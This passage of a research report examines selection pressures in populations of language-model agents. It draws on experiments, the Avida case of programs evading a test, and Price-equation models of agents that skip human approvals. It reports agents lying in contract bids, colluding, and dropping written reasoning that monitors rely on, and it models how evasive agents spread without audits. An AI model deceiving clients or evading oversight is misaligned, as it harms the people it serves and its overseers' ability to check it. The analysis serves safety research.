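Pilgrim and colleagues built a population of this kind in their arithmetic market of October 2026. They recorded every answer, traced each new agent back to its parent, and counted the tokens each agent wrote (tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes). Of the experiments with language-model agents discussed here, this one isolates selection best, although its agents had no overseer to evade.

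### Two markets with different prices

All twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with 1,000 units of currency. In each round, they all got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent earned 100 units for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost one unit. Each run lasted 25 rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market and the version without money ten times, with the same sets of questions.

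The starting agents got about 37% of the answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per problem. At those rates, an average agent lost roughly 210 units a round in either market, which would bankrupt it in about five rounds. To make a profit, it had to get more than 80% of the answers right in the accuracy market or write fewer than 100 tokens per problem in the token market.

| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
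|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Every run of the accuracy market ended with higher accuracy and longer answers than every run of the token market. The average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units a round when the experiment stopped, so selection for short answers was probably still going on.

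Late in the accuracy market, prompts included instructions to work through each problem step by step and double-check calculations. In the token market, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". Neither the agents nor the model that reworded their prompts had any information about the prices. Some rewordings happened to include instructions to be brief, and the agents that received them went bankrupt less often and had their prompts copied more often.

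### Change without selection

The version without money tests for mutation bias, a tendency of the rewording to lean in one direction. If the model often added advice to be careful, the whole population could become more careful even if nobody rewarded care.

Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, and token use rose too. With only ten runs, neither rise was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. But both went in the same direction as in the accuracy market, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out some bias, so it would be a mistake to credit selection with all of that market's rise from 37% to 94%. The final gap between the two versions is a safer estimate of selection's effect. It was 27 percentage points and statistically significant.

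Even that comparison is inexact, because the version without money replaced two agents every round, while the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74. Prompts in the accuracy market were therefore reworded fewer times and had fewer chances to pick up a bias.

The token market gives stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy and token use both fell there but tended to rise in the version without money. Final accuracy was 57 points lower in the token market than in that version. The only change that Pilgrim and colleagues can't attribute to selection is the longer answers in the accuracy market, because their final length didn't differ significantly from the length without money.

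Chance also changed the populations. Each run began with twenty founding agents. In the version without money, an average of 6.7 of them still had descendants at the end, and since no lineage had an advantage, the loss of the others was due to drift. In the token market, an average of 1.3 founding lineages survived, and in eight of the ten runs every remaining agent descended from the same founder.

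An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had already shown the need for such a comparison. They had twelve agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets double that amount. Everyone ends up with more if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources and accepting gifts. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation, and donors saw a short record of how the recipient and its earlier partners had behaved. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

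Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, GPT-4o populations became less cooperative, and Gemini 1.5 Flash populations showed no reliable trend. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. In those two, first-generation agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if initial generosity is above some threshold.

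Part of the change looks like selection. In the best Claude run, survival favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. However, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes pointed out that rewriting strategies could therefore have its own bias, which they had not ruled out.

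Another complication is that the agents knew from their instructions that they should finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half would survive. A new agent could therefore work out a good strategy instead of just inheriting one. Selection, deliberate planning and possibly mutation bias all contributed to the rise in cooperation, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

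### Traits that change together

By the end, agents in the token market were wrong nine times out of ten, although the market didn't reward wrong answers. This happened because token use and accuracy are correlated. Across the 1,751 agents in all three versions, the correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and is more likely to get a long multiplication right.

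Accurate agents wrote more and so left fewer copies. By the Price equation, average accuracy therefore had to fall, even though nothing penalized accuracy directly.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the same equation to the later stages of training a single model. It uses "hitchhikers" to mean traits that the reward doesn't explicitly target but that still undergo selection during training. Hitchhiking differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task the score was meant to reward. The arithmetic agents couldn't have hacked a reward in this sense, because they didn't know what the market paid for.

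Two traits can also spread together by accident, but this is a poor explanation for the fall in accuracy. If one founder's descendants take over, anything else in its prompt may spread with them, even if it has no effect on cost. This could happen in the market, where most runs ended with a single lineage. But token use and accuracy were about as strongly correlated in the version without money, where many lineages survived. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes from the model.

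Correlated traits could also make agents harder to oversee. People commonly monitor an agent by reading the reasoning it writes down, but some of the successful prompts in the token market forbade the agent to write any, which would leave a monitor little to read. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test monitoring, and these agents had an advantage because they were cheaper to run, not because they were hard to check. But a company that selected agents on cost could lose much of its ability to supervise them in the same way, without intending to.

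Customers can counter this by checking the work. At token-market prices, an agent with the average final results of the accuracy market pays 283 units more per problem than one with the average final results of the token market, but its error rate is 84 percentage points lower. A fine of about 340 units for each wrong answer would be enough to make the more accurate agent earn more. If customers checked only one answer in five, the fine would have to be about 1,700 units. This calculation is rough, since an agent somewhere between the two might do better than either, and Pilgrim and colleagues didn't run a market that priced both traits.

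### What the arithmetic market leaves out

The experiment used one model and one kind of task. The agents affected one another only through the rule for replacing bankrupt agents. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't let them talk, trade with one another or set prices, in order to exclude collusion and strategy. They also tuned the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot, so the results don't show how often evolution would happen with untuned settings.

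A larger limit is that the researchers set the rule for converting money into copies, so this was a breeder scenario. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would ever take over their own copying, or how often real companies copy agents based on profit alone.

The token market result weakens one reassuring part of the comparison with dogs. A breeder who wants a docile dog soon notices if it bites, but customers of an arithmetic service may not know that the answers are wrong. Selection on cost can then ruin the product even though humans fully control the process. Pilgrim and colleagues think the result resembles the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks predicted, since the agents kept their costs down while giving useless answers. That fits Hendrycks's very broad use of "selfish", but none of these agents sought power or avoided a check.

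### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Many experiments that researchers describe as evolution have no selection among agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), for example, two agents bid for a contract in each of fifty scenarios, and each agent revised its own instructions after a session. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines, and the client saw only what the bidders said. The study compared six models, and an auditing model with access to the private profiles counted the false claims.

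After one such revision, when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% and Qwen3-Max's from 8% to 44%. The share of turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 68% for Qwen3-Max. Both measures also rose for the other four models.

Most of the deception was there from the start, though Ying and colleagues describe the result as the spontaneous emergence of deception. The six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision and in 90% to 98% after it. The agents mainly changed by lying in more of their turns. The experiment doesn't show how much of their success came from the extra lies and how much from better bids.

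Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after revising its instructions with guidance towards honesty, but it isn't clear how honest it was. Deception appeared in fewer of its turns, but the average number of deceptive claims per session rose above five, compared with under four for agents that revised without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims.

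Ying and colleagues tested how well strategies transfer, which is the finding most relevant to selection. They took instructions that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every time with instructions from deception-guided revision, while Qwen won 67% of the time with honesty-guided ones. Agents that had not revised their instructions won between 11% and 22% of the time. If companies copied winning bidders from one market to another, deceptive instructions might spread faster than honest ones. But nobody copied bidders in this experiment. Each agent kept its own revised instructions, so the change happened entirely within agents.

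For the same reason, the experiment doesn't support the claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everyone follows it. Testing this would require adding a few honest agents to a population of deceptive ones and counting the descendants of each. The arena also leaves out most of the reputational damage from lying. A real client who discovered the lie could refuse to hire the agent again.

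### Agents that imitate one another

A behaviour can also spread through a population without any agent being replaced. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, had eight agents, all running on the same model, decide whether to collude in each of three rounds. Collusion succeeded only if enough agents joined. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Before each new round, every agent saw what the others had done and how it had turned out.

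Han and colleagues had first trained some versions of the model to avoid colluding. When collusion needed at least four agents to succeed, one training method lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% and another lowered it to 35.7%. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged more agents to join in later rounds, including agents trained not to. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When six or eight colluders were needed, early failures discouraged the agents and collusion often fell almost to zero.

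The threshold and the training varied across these tests, and the choice that spread was one that agents could see others making. The researchers didn't remove or copy any agents, and agents that grew rich had no successors. Imitation within a fixed group explains the whole result. The word "collusion" may make the behavior sound worse than it was. In the run with five, seven and eight colluders, the agents described their choice as sharing information, and sharing was the best choice for everyone once enough of them did it.

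In another experiment by Han and colleagues, a single agent developed, through experience, a fault similar to the one seen in the token market. It could solve maths problems by reasoning directly, which used few resources, or with a coding tool, which used more but was more accurate. After a series of easy problems that direct reasoning usually solved, the agent used the tool less. In a version trained to use the tool, tool use fell from 57% to 17% over five rounds, and accuracy on hard problems fell from 59% to 45%.

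In both experiments, methods that used fewer resources became more common and mistakes increased. The maths agent adjusted its behaviour in response to its rewards, whereas the arithmetic agents learned nothing and the population changed because some agents left and others were copied. Since accuracy fell in both cases, telling the two processes apart requires a record of which agents left, which were copied and what each agent learned.

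### Selection within the training of one model

Training can involve selection even with only one model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post, and twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model further on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

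The trained models won more often. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Despite instructions to stay truthful, the trained models also produced harmful content more often in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou summarise.

The percentages in the abstract make these changes sound larger than they were. The reported 188.6% rise in social media disinformation was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of the Qwen model's posts. On the same task, the Llama model's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. For elections, the abstract combines the Llama model's 4.9% gain in votes with the Qwen model's 22.3% rise in disinformation. It is worrying that the models became slightly less honest without anyone asking them to, but competition for an audience didn't always have this effect.

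Selection here acted on messages rather than agents. The versions of a message differed, the audience decided which one survived, and training made future messages resemble it. No agent went out of business or was copied more than a rival. Selection among agents would require a company to run several trained models and replace the less popular ones with copies of the most popular.

The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that score best. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many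 tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was diverse enough. This kind of selection acts on the behaviours of one model. It may determine what an agent is like before a company makes the first copy, and so affect which agents a market can select from.

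### Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

The clearest example of selection for evasion is much older than language-model agents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who watched computer programs evolve in unexpected ways. One comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with Avida, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves by running their own code. Copying errors produce mutants, and a mutant that replicates faster normally takes over.

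Ofria wanted to stop replication from speeding up so he could study other effects of mutation. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system tested it in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then replication rates began to rise again. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly back in the main population.

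Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. The organisms still evaded the test, by performing the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had about an even chance of appearing slow during the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population and deleting any organism that was about to replicate faster than its ancestors.

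These programs were far too simple to understand that someone was testing them, so the case supports the argument that an imperfect check can select for evasion without any scheming. It also suggests that an isolated test is easier to evade than monitoring during normal operation.

But Avida was unusually favourable to evasion. The check penalised fast replication, which gives a lineage more copies, so any mutant that evaded the check had a large advantage. A company's agents don't automatically get copied more when they break a rule.

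The nearest example of selection for taking resources comes from Tierra, the digital world in which parasites evolved. The parasites had lost the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead, which made them shorter and therefore quicker to copy. They exploited another program's code but didn't accumulate anything.

### Which traits selection favoured

In the arithmetic market and the donor game, agents became rich through accuracy, brevity or, in some populations, generosity. The success of the richer agents is not evidence that selection favours gathering resources, because the researchers made wealth the condition for survival.

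None of the experiments with language-model agents had both an overseer to evade and a way for agents that evaded it to leave more copies of themselves. The only positive entries in the last column therefore come from digital organisms.

| Experiment | What produced the change | Selection for evasion or resource gathering? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy market | Selection among agents, possibly helped by biased rewording | Neither; accuracy spread |
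| Pilgrim and colleagues, token market | Selection among agents | Neither; short answers spread, and accuracy fell with them |
| Vallinder and Hughes, donor game | A mixture of selection, planning and possibly biased rewriting | Neither; generosity rose or fell depending on the model |
| Ying and colleagues, bidding arena | Agents revising their own instructions | Neither; deception increased, but nobody copied the agents |
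| Han and colleagues, coordination game | Agents imitating others | Neither; collusion spread when it was easy |
| El and Zou, audience approval | Selection among one model's messages during training | Neither; most kinds of harmful content increased slightly |
| Avida, as told by Lehman and colleagues | Selection among programs that copied themselves | Evasion of a test |
| Tierra | Selection among programs that copied themselves | Resource gathering, in the form of parasitism |

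## The view that selection belongs to the population and its environment

Pilgrim and colleagues built two arithmetic markets that began with the same kind of population and ended with opposite ones. This suggests that selection is a property of a population and its environment together, and that nobody could find it by examining one agent.

Selection changes the mix of kinds in a population, and a single agent isn't a mix. Scoring an agent on selection would then be a category mistake, because it applies a description to the wrong type of thing. Election turnout, for example, is the share of eligible voters who vote. Many facts about individual voters affect it, such as how far they live from a polling station, but a single voter doesn't have a turnout. The conditions that create selection pressure aren't features of the agent either, just as rain on polling day isn't a feature of the voters.

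This view goes further than calling selection relational. A key's ability to open the front door depends on the lock, but the key still has that ability. Turnout, however, belongs to an electorate, and no change in a voter's surroundings would give that voter a turnout of 62%. A designer of an agenticness scheme could therefore accept scores that depend on the environment, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do with efficacy, and still have good reason to leave selection out.

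A population can have a single member, but selection in a population of one agent is always zero. It is therefore even less informative than turnout among one voter, which is always either 0% or 100% and only repeats whether that person voted.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses in his formal argument, takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a company runs agents that must ask a person for approval before certain steps, and some occasionally don't ask. Let z be the share of tasks on which an agent evades oversight. Let W be the number of copies it leaves in the next round, counting the agent itself if it stays in use. Copies behave exactly like the agent they came from. "Avg" means the average over all the agents now in use.

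The average evasion rate now is avg(z). In the next round, each agent's value of z will appear W times. The new average is therefore the sum of W × z over all the agents, divided by the sum of W, which is the same as:

new average = avg(W × z) / avg(W)

Subtracting the old average gives the change:

change = avg(W × z) / avg(W) − avg(z) = [avg(W × z) − avg(W) × avg(z)] / avg(W)

The part in square brackets is the covariance between W and z, so:

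**change in average evasion = Cov(W, z) / avg(W)**

If every agent left twice as many copies, the covariance would double but the mix would change no faster. Dividing by avg(W) corrects for this. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, builds in this correction by measuring each agent's fitness relative to the average, so the formula needs no division.

With only one agent, avg(W × z) equals avg(W) × avg(z), so the covariance is zero however often the agent evades oversight (z) and however many copies it leaves (W). Measuring selection separately for each agent would therefore always give zero.

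The full equation has a second term, which Gardner calls transmission, for differences between parents and their offspring. This term would include any bias in the arithmetic market's rewording. It would also include all of the change in the bidding arena of Ying and colleagues, where the covariance was zero because every agent left exactly one successor, itself.

Some biologists think the equation is empty because it follows from definitions alone. Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. The definition requires a unit, such as an agent, and an "arena", the whole set of units over which one calculates the covariance. If Gardner is right, selection is by definition a property of a set. That settles how to use the word "selection" but not what causes the covariance.

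### Careful and evasive agents

Suppose the company has two kinds of agent. Careful agents evade oversight on 1% of tasks and evasive agents on 20%. Evasive agents start as 5% of the population. Skipping approval saves time, so managers copy evasive agents slightly more often. Each evasive agent leaves 1.1 copies per round, compared with 1.0 for each careful agent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores chance.

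Average evasion starts at 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.95%. With two kinds of agent, the covariance is the product of their two shares, the difference in copies and the difference in evasion, or 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 19 percentage points, which is about 0.09 points. Dividing by average fitness, which is 1.005, barely changes this. Average evasion therefore rises imperceptibly in one round, from 1.95% to 2.04%.

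Now suppose that the company also audits its agents and retires enough of the evasive ones to cut their copies to 0.9 per round.

| Round | Evasive agents, no audits | Average evasion, no audits | Evasive agents, with audits | Average evasion, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.0% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 12% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 26% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 48% | 10.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
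| 50 | 86% | 17.4% | 0.03% | 1.0% |

Without audits, average evasion rises about ninefold, though no agent has changed. If the company tested one agent of each kind before the first round and after the fiftieth, it would get evasion rates of 1% and 20% both times. With audits, a company with 1,000 agents would probably have no evasive ones left by the end. Both versions of the company start with the same agents, so the agents' own features can't explain why only one population ends up evasive.

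Gardner notes that the covariance can also be written as the variance of the trait, which measures how much the agents differ, multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates fitness to the trait. In the company example, each extra percentage point of evasion goes with about 0.005 more copies without audits and about 0.005 fewer with them. The audits reversed the slope but did not at first change the variance. This gives "the population and its environment" a fairly exact meaning. The variance describes the population, and the slope depends on both what the environment rewards and what the agents do to earn the reward.

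The variance explains why the rise is slow at first. When the two kinds are equally common, average evasion rises by about 0.45 points a round, five times as fast as at the start, even though each kind leaves as many copies as before. Once all the agents are evasive, selection on evasion stops. A company in that position would have the worst oversight problem but no selection on evasion, so measuring selection can't replace measuring how the agents behave.

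A fixed limit on the number of agents makes the number of successors each one leaves depend on the others. If the company has room for only 1,000 agents, it has to scale down the number of copies each agent gets to fit. A careful agent then leaves an average of about 0.995 successors in the first round but about 0.92 by round 50, even though it does the same work, because its competitors have changed.

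### Selection pressures and emergent agency as separate risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed classifications of risks from groups of AI agents, treats selection in much the same way. It identifies three ways such groups can fail. Agents may fail to coordinate although they share a goal, come into conflict over different goals, or collude where people want them to compete. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. They are selection pressures, emergent agency, unequal access to information, network effects, unstable dynamics, problems with trust and commitment, and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents.

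Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape the evolution of systems "by influencing adaptation to the environment's demands". They distinguish these from competitive pressures, which can exist even when nothing can adapt. For instance, two unchanging programs that bid for the same contract every week are competing, but no selection occurs if nobody ever replaces or copies either one.

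Hammond and colleagues define selection pressure more broadly than this report does. They call gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step during training, the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. But they compare it to the development of a single organism, and they compare evolution to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. So although gradient descent can act on a single model, their example need not contradict the claim that one agent can't be under selection. Where training does involve selection in the narrower sense, as in El and Zou's experiment, the population consists of messages.

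Some of their examples involve traits that competition could favour. If developers choose agents by how they perform relative to others, an agent benefits when others do worse, so spiteful agents may do well. Other traits come from human data. People in negotiations often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and a model trained on human writing could pick up the same habit. A third set of examples concerns capabilities, such as the tool use and coordination that agents learned in a simulated game of hide-and-seek as they kept exploiting each other's weaknesses. The hide-and-seek case is mostly learning within agents, so it would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation unless someone was also copying the winners.

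They also recommend studying the "intensity of selection", meaning how quickly agents adopt the successful behaviours of others, or how quickly users and developers replace one kind of agent with another. Researchers can measure this, but the result is usually specific to one population and one domain. This makes it hard to report on an agent's scorecard, because the same agent would need a different number for each population it joined.

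Emergent agency, a separate factor, means that a group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has alone. A termite colony can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to. Hammond and colleagues give the example of three narrow AI systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. If someone connected them, the combination might be able to design dangerous compounds. Their example of an emergent goal is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together they gradually shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues would say that such a group has a goal if saying so helps to predict what it does.

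They admit that this is speculative. Emergent agency is the only one of the seven factors without a case study, because they knew of no example that involved advanced AI agents or posed an obvious risk. The nearest case is a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control.

Hammond and colleagues say that their factors can overlap, but there are good reasons to distinguish selection from group agency. The company with evasive agents has selection without any shared goal, and the agents need not communicate, so evidence of selection in a population is not evidence that the population has become an agent. The three chemistry systems could become dangerous on the day someone connects them, before anyone has copied or removed a system, so a group agent with a fixed membership may have no selection among its members.

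*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, also lists the two separately, as does the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Hammond and colleagues. This agreement adds little support, since both list the same seven factors and the summary comes from the foundation that published the original. But the summary describes the sources of selection pressure more concretely, as competition, repeated rounds of deployment and continual learning.

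### Causal process or statistical summary

The population view of selection has two rival versions in the philosophy of biology. *Natural Selection as a Population-Level Causal Process* (Millstein, 2006) argues that selection is a causal process that operates at the level of the population. *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (Matthen and Ariew, 2002) argues that it is only a statistical summary of what happens to individuals. Millstein's *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity* separates the question of whether selection happens to populations or to organisms from the question of whether it is a causal process or a summary of lower-level processes.

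Matthen and Ariew distinguish two meanings of "fitness". In everyday explanations, fitness is an overall competitive advantage that comes from an organism's heritable traits, and people say that it causes a population to change. In the mathematics of genetics, fitness is the expected rate at which a type will grow relative to others. They deny that fitness in the second sense causes anything. The expected return on an investment is only an estimate of its growth, so it doesn't make the investment grow. Likewise, evasive agents spread because of events such as a manager seeing that a job was finished early and starting another copy, not because of the figure of 1.1 copies.

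Their main target is the philosopher Elliott Sober, who compared evolution to Newton's mechanics. On Sober's account, selection, mutation and drift are separate forces on a population that add up, as gravity and air resistance do for a falling ball. Matthen and Ariew reply that drift isn't a separate force. If someone tosses a fair coin four times and gets four heads, the coin and the way the person tossed it explain the result, just as they would have explained two heads, with no extra "chance force" at work in the less likely case.

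The same problem arises for single events. Matthen and Ariew imagine two organisms that differ only in eyesight. In one story, the organism with poor eyesight falls off a cliff, and in the other, lightning kills the one with good eyesight. They reject calling the first death selection and the second drift, because theories of selection deal in probabilities and set aside the details of particular deaths to find the factors that make a difference on average. If they are right, one can't identify selection in the removal of a single agent. Their argument seems less compelling for software, since a company's records may state that it retired an agent because an audit caught it skipping approvals, but such a record explains only one removal. Whether such agents are becoming rarer depends on how many the company keeps and copies elsewhere.

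Matthen and Ariew also compare selection to water coming to the boil. The heating looks like one orderly process, but up close the energy moves irregularly and sometimes in the wrong direction. Heat flow is a trend across many molecular events, and they think selection is likewise a "running tally" of births and deaths. With real agents in place of averages, the share of evasive agents would probably also rise irregularly, falling in some rounds.

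Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002) similarly argue in *The Trials of Life* that selection and drift aren't forces, and that explanations based on selection rely on the statistical structure of a population, not on causes that act on its members.

The case for a causal reading is that people can change the outcome by changing the population. If the company replaced all its agents with copies of one careful version, average evasion would stop rising, even if managers still rewarded speed. The company would need to change only the variation among its agents, which no single agent has. A defender of the statistical reading could answer that this is arithmetic. Sending the tallest people out of a room lowers the average height, but the drop isn't a separate event from their leaving.

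The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Matthen and Ariew allow that fitness values may count as "probabilistic causes" of trends, and deny only that they are causes in the sense that applies to fundamental physical processes. Very little outside physics meets that standard, and a company that wants to know whether audits will reduce evasion needs only a probabilistic cause. Both sides also attribute selection to the population rather than to a single organism or agent, since one side sees it as a process in the population and the other as a summary of the population.

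### What is left for the environment

The statistical reading might still undermine the other half of the view, that selection belongs to the environment. If selection is a tally of agents, it describes those agents, and the environment doesn't exert it on a population the way wind exerts a force on a sail. "Selection pressure" would then be partly a metaphor.

But the events in the tally still have causes, and many of them lie in the environment. When an auditor retires an agent for skipping an approval, the audit helps cause that removal, whichever reading is right. Matthen and Ariew's own account of explanation includes such causes. They think a good explanation of an evolutionary outcome should specify all the relevant conditions, including how organisms interact with their environment, and then compare how likely the outcome was with how likely it would have been under other conditions.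 For example, to understand why selection didn't eliminate sickle-cell anaemia, a harmful inherited disease, they compare populations exposed to malaria with populations where malaria isn't a factor. People with one copy of the gene are partly protected against malaria. Comparing the company with audits to the same company without them gives the same kind of explanation.

The statistical reading casts doubt on dividing responsibility for selection into shares. Matthen and Ariew imagine an eighteen-year-old man who has a collision at night, in the rain, after three pints of beer. An insurer can estimate how much each factor raises the risk across many drivers, but they deny that the factors were separate influences on this crash. The Price equation gives another reason for doubt, because it multiplies variance by slope. The result can't be split into percentages due to the agents and the environment,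 just as a rectangle's area can't be split into percentages due to its length and width. There is no selection on evasion if the agents don't differ, or if the company's rewards and penalties have nothing to do with evasion.

A difference in environments isn't enough for selection either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two genetic types of a plant that grow and reproduce equally well in the same soil. Their seeds scatter at random over ground partly contaminated with lead, and by chance more seeds of one type land on the contaminated parts. The other type then leaves more offspring, but the entry counts this as drift because the types don't differ in any way that affects reproduction. Something similar could happen to two versions of an agent that differ only in name, if most copies of one version happened to be at a company that closed.

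This case also shows a limit of the simple Price equation. In the round when the company closes, the agents' names covary with how many copies they leave, so by that equation there is selection on names. Gardner deals with chance effects by using expected fitness, which is averaged over all possible outcomes. Before the versions were allocated to companies, both had the same expected number of copies, so the covariance was zero. The correction works only if the average includes this chance allocation. An analyst who started after the allocation would still find a difference in expected copies.

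### Individuals live, die and leave copies

Individuals, not populations, skip approvals or go bankrupt, and managers copy particular agents. Some philosophers therefore place the causes of selection in individuals. In *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals*, Bourrat (2019) defends this view against McLoone, who had argued that it was inconsistent. Bourrat replies that McLoone's reasoning would turn every causal claim on any subject into a claim about populations, which is implausible. He counts Bouchard and Rosenberg, Glennan, and Otsuka among the other defenders of individual causes, and Millstein, Reisman and Forber, and Stephens among those who favour population-level causes.

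The individual view describes the evasive agents quite well. A manager copies one agent because it finished early, and it finished early because it skipped an approval. This explanation doesn't mention a population. Explanations like this for every agent over fifty rounds would together account for the whole rise in average evasion from about 2% to about 17%.

But no story on the list is enough to show whether selection is happening. An evasive agent could skip the same approval, finish equally early and impress the same manager in a company where every agent is evasive, and there the average would stay at 20%. If its rivals saved even more time and left 1.2 copies each, its kind would become rarer even though it still left 1.1. Telling these cases apart requires knowing about the other agents. Similarly, each vote is one person's act, and a full list of votes fixes the turnout, but no single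 voter has a turnout. Bourrat's title draws a compatible distinction, placing the causes in individuals but describing evolution as being about populations.

The make-up of a population can also affect how its members fare. Hammond and colleagues mention frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is. Suppose the company ignores evasion until more than 20% of its agents are evasive, then audits until the share falls below 20% again. Evasive agents would leave 1.1 copies each when below the threshold and 0.9 when above it. Starting from 5%, their share would pass the threshold after seventeen rounds and then stay close to it. An evasive agent's success would depend on how many other agents were evasive, even if it never interacted with them.

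A defender of individual causes can accept this too. An executive reads a report and orders an audit, and an auditor retires an agent. All of these events happen to or through individuals. The dispute over where the causes are may therefore have no practical test. We can still decide what to put on a scorecard without settling it, because a lone agent has no rate of selection even if the causes are individual.

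The objection does show that selection depends on the agents as well as the environment. Auditors can catch only agents that evade something, and managers who reward speed will favour evasion only if evading makes an agent faster. If the developer changed the evasive version so that skipping approval no longer saved it any time, its advantage would disappear, even if the company's rules and rewards stayed the same.

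## The view that selection is partly a property of the agents under it

On this view, selection depends on what the agents do as well as on their environment, so an agent's scorecard should record that agent's part in it. A defender can accept that a rate of selection describes a population, but each agent still has a fitness, and some agents can change what their environment rewards.

### Dimensions that already depend on surroundings

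One argument for the view is that dimensions of agenticness already in use, such as efficacy, depend partly on an agent's surroundings. On the scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use, connecting a warehouse agent with limited powers to a real forklift instead of a simulated one could raise its efficacy from 1 to 3 without any change to the agent. If efficacy counts towards agenticness, selection should not be excluded just because it also depends partly on the agent's surroundings.

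This seems right, but it removes only one objection. Efficacy measures what an agent can do to its surroundings. An agent that can only observe has an efficacy of 0 in every kind of environment, so a more important environment raises efficacy only if the agent has some power to act. Selection pressure doesn't require that power. If a company saved money by deleting agents with long prompts, an agent that sorted emails into two folders would be as exposed as one that ran a factory.

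Environmental complexity doesn't help the argument much either, because Shavit and colleagues treat it as an ability to cope with complex environments. Selection pressure is something that happens to an agent rather than an ability it has, and it ends when the company changes its policy.

The comparison would work better if agents had some ability or tendency that corresponded to selection pressure the way playing well in a hurry corresponds to being short of time. Fitness is the obvious candidate.

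### Fitness as a disposition

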